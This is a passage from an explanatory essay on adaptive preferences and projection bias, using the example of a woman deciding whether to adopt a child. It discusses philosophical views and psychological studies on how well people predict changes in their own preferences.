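Jon Elster discussed such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called a preference *adaptive* if an unconscious process has fitted it to what the person can get, to spare her frustration. He distinguished this process from *character planning*, in which someone deliberately tries to change her desires, as a Stoic might. He thought adaptive preferences were a reason not to judge social arrangements only by how well they satisfy people's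 wants.

Unlike the fox, Ruth can have either life at the time she chooses. But once she has adopted, her old life will be out of reach, and that may be one reason she stops missing it.

Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences, which a person has because her options are limited, can be rational and worth pursuing if she endorses them on reflection. This seems right for someone who learns that she isn't good enough to be a concert pianist and comes to prefer teaching. Telling her to keep wanting the concert career would only make her miserable. If she can't endorse the change once she thinks about how it came about, she has less reason to act on the new preference.

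However, a change in preferences can itself cause the person to endorse it. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant person into adopting a child. When she learns what it did, she is glad, because she now loves her child more than anything. Her endorsement doesn't make the manipulation acceptable, but it would be strange to tell her that her love for her child isn't a good reason to look after him.

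Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences are a red herring. If something is wrong with the preferences of a person who accepts oppression, we should be able to say what it is without mentioning that they are adaptive. His view fits the examples fairly well. The contented subject's life may lack freedom or respect, and the government wronged the adoptive parent by manipulating her. The pianist's change of preference is also adaptive, but nothing seems wrong with it.

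Pettigrew's weights offer some protection, since the oppressed woman may give little weight to a self whose values are far from her own. But Ruth's values as a parent might be just as far from her present ones. To treat the two women differently, we have to consider what they would come to value or how the change would happen, and the utilities don't include either.

Loyalty to what one already cares about may also bear on the choice. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, considers a person who would take a pill to exchange his attachments for others that would bring him more well-being. It asks whether he could really cherish his family if he would abandon them on those terms. Drawing on Dorsey, it suggests that he may owe it to himself, or to his attachments, to honour them. The objection applies less strongly to Ruth because she can become a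 parent without ceasing to care about her friends. She would give them less time, but she would not be exchanging them for greater well-being.

### Do people foresee how they will change?

A good rule for combining the selves' utilities won't help Ruth much if she badly misjudges her later preferences. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some said how much their personality, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered.

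In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see a concert today by their favourite band from ten years earlier. The first group seemed to overestimate how long their taste in music would last, although some may have overestimated how well the band would age.

The larger comparisons are harder to interpret. People may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against a survey that had followed the same people for about ten years, but they had no such check for favourite foods or hobbies. Predictions can also look too cautious even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose half of all people will become two points more outgoing and half two points less, and nobody knows which group she is in. Everyone's best guess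 is that she will stay the same, so the average predicted change is zero, but the average size of the actual change is two points. In 2022, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found that the gap between reported past change and predicted future change was smaller among Japanese participants than among Americans.

*Projection bias* is a more specific mistake. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2003 that people predict the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In their simplest model, the predicted utility is

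(1 − α) × true later utility + α × utility by present tastes

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who expects no change. The hungry office workers in Amsterdam who ordered more unhealthy snacks for the following week fit this pattern.

Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang tested for projection bias in 2007 with catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing. If people order too much on cold days because they overestimate how much they will want a warm coat later, they should return more of what they ordered on those days. Conlin and colleagues estimated that ordering on a day 30°F colder made a return about 4% more likely. Meghan Busse and three co-authors found in 2015, using more than 40 million vehicle transactions, that the weather on the day of purchase also affects whether people buy convertibles. They pointed out that projection bias isn't the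 only explanation, since buyers may simply pay more attention to the roof on a sunny day.

Ruth could easily combine projection bias with a reasonable concern for her present values. Suppose she gives her present self a weight of 0.25. If she predicted her later utility correctly, adopting would be worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75, and she should adopt. But if her projection bias α is also 0.25, she predicts that parenthood will be worth only 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.75 to her later self. Adopting then seems to be worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 7.75 ≈ 6.8, and she decides against it. She has counted her present tastes twice, because she gives them weight in the decision and also lets them distort her forecast.

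Choosing snacks, coats and cars is very different from choosing to have children, and researchers can't randomly assign people to become parents. Mathony and Messerli compared studies of how well people predict their happiness after various events, and found that people's predictions were no worse for transformative experiences than for others. This counts against Paul's claim that such experiences are uniquely hard to forecast, if happiness is a good measure of what she has in mind.

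Maike Luhmann and colleagues found in 2012 that parents' life satisfaction falls on average after a birth and stays below its earlier level for several years. Yet by Geißler and Laude's figures, about four-fifths of parents don't regret having children. Many parents may be less satisfied than they were and still prefer the life they have. If Ruth asks other parents about their experience, she should ask both how satisfied they are and whether they would choose to have children again.
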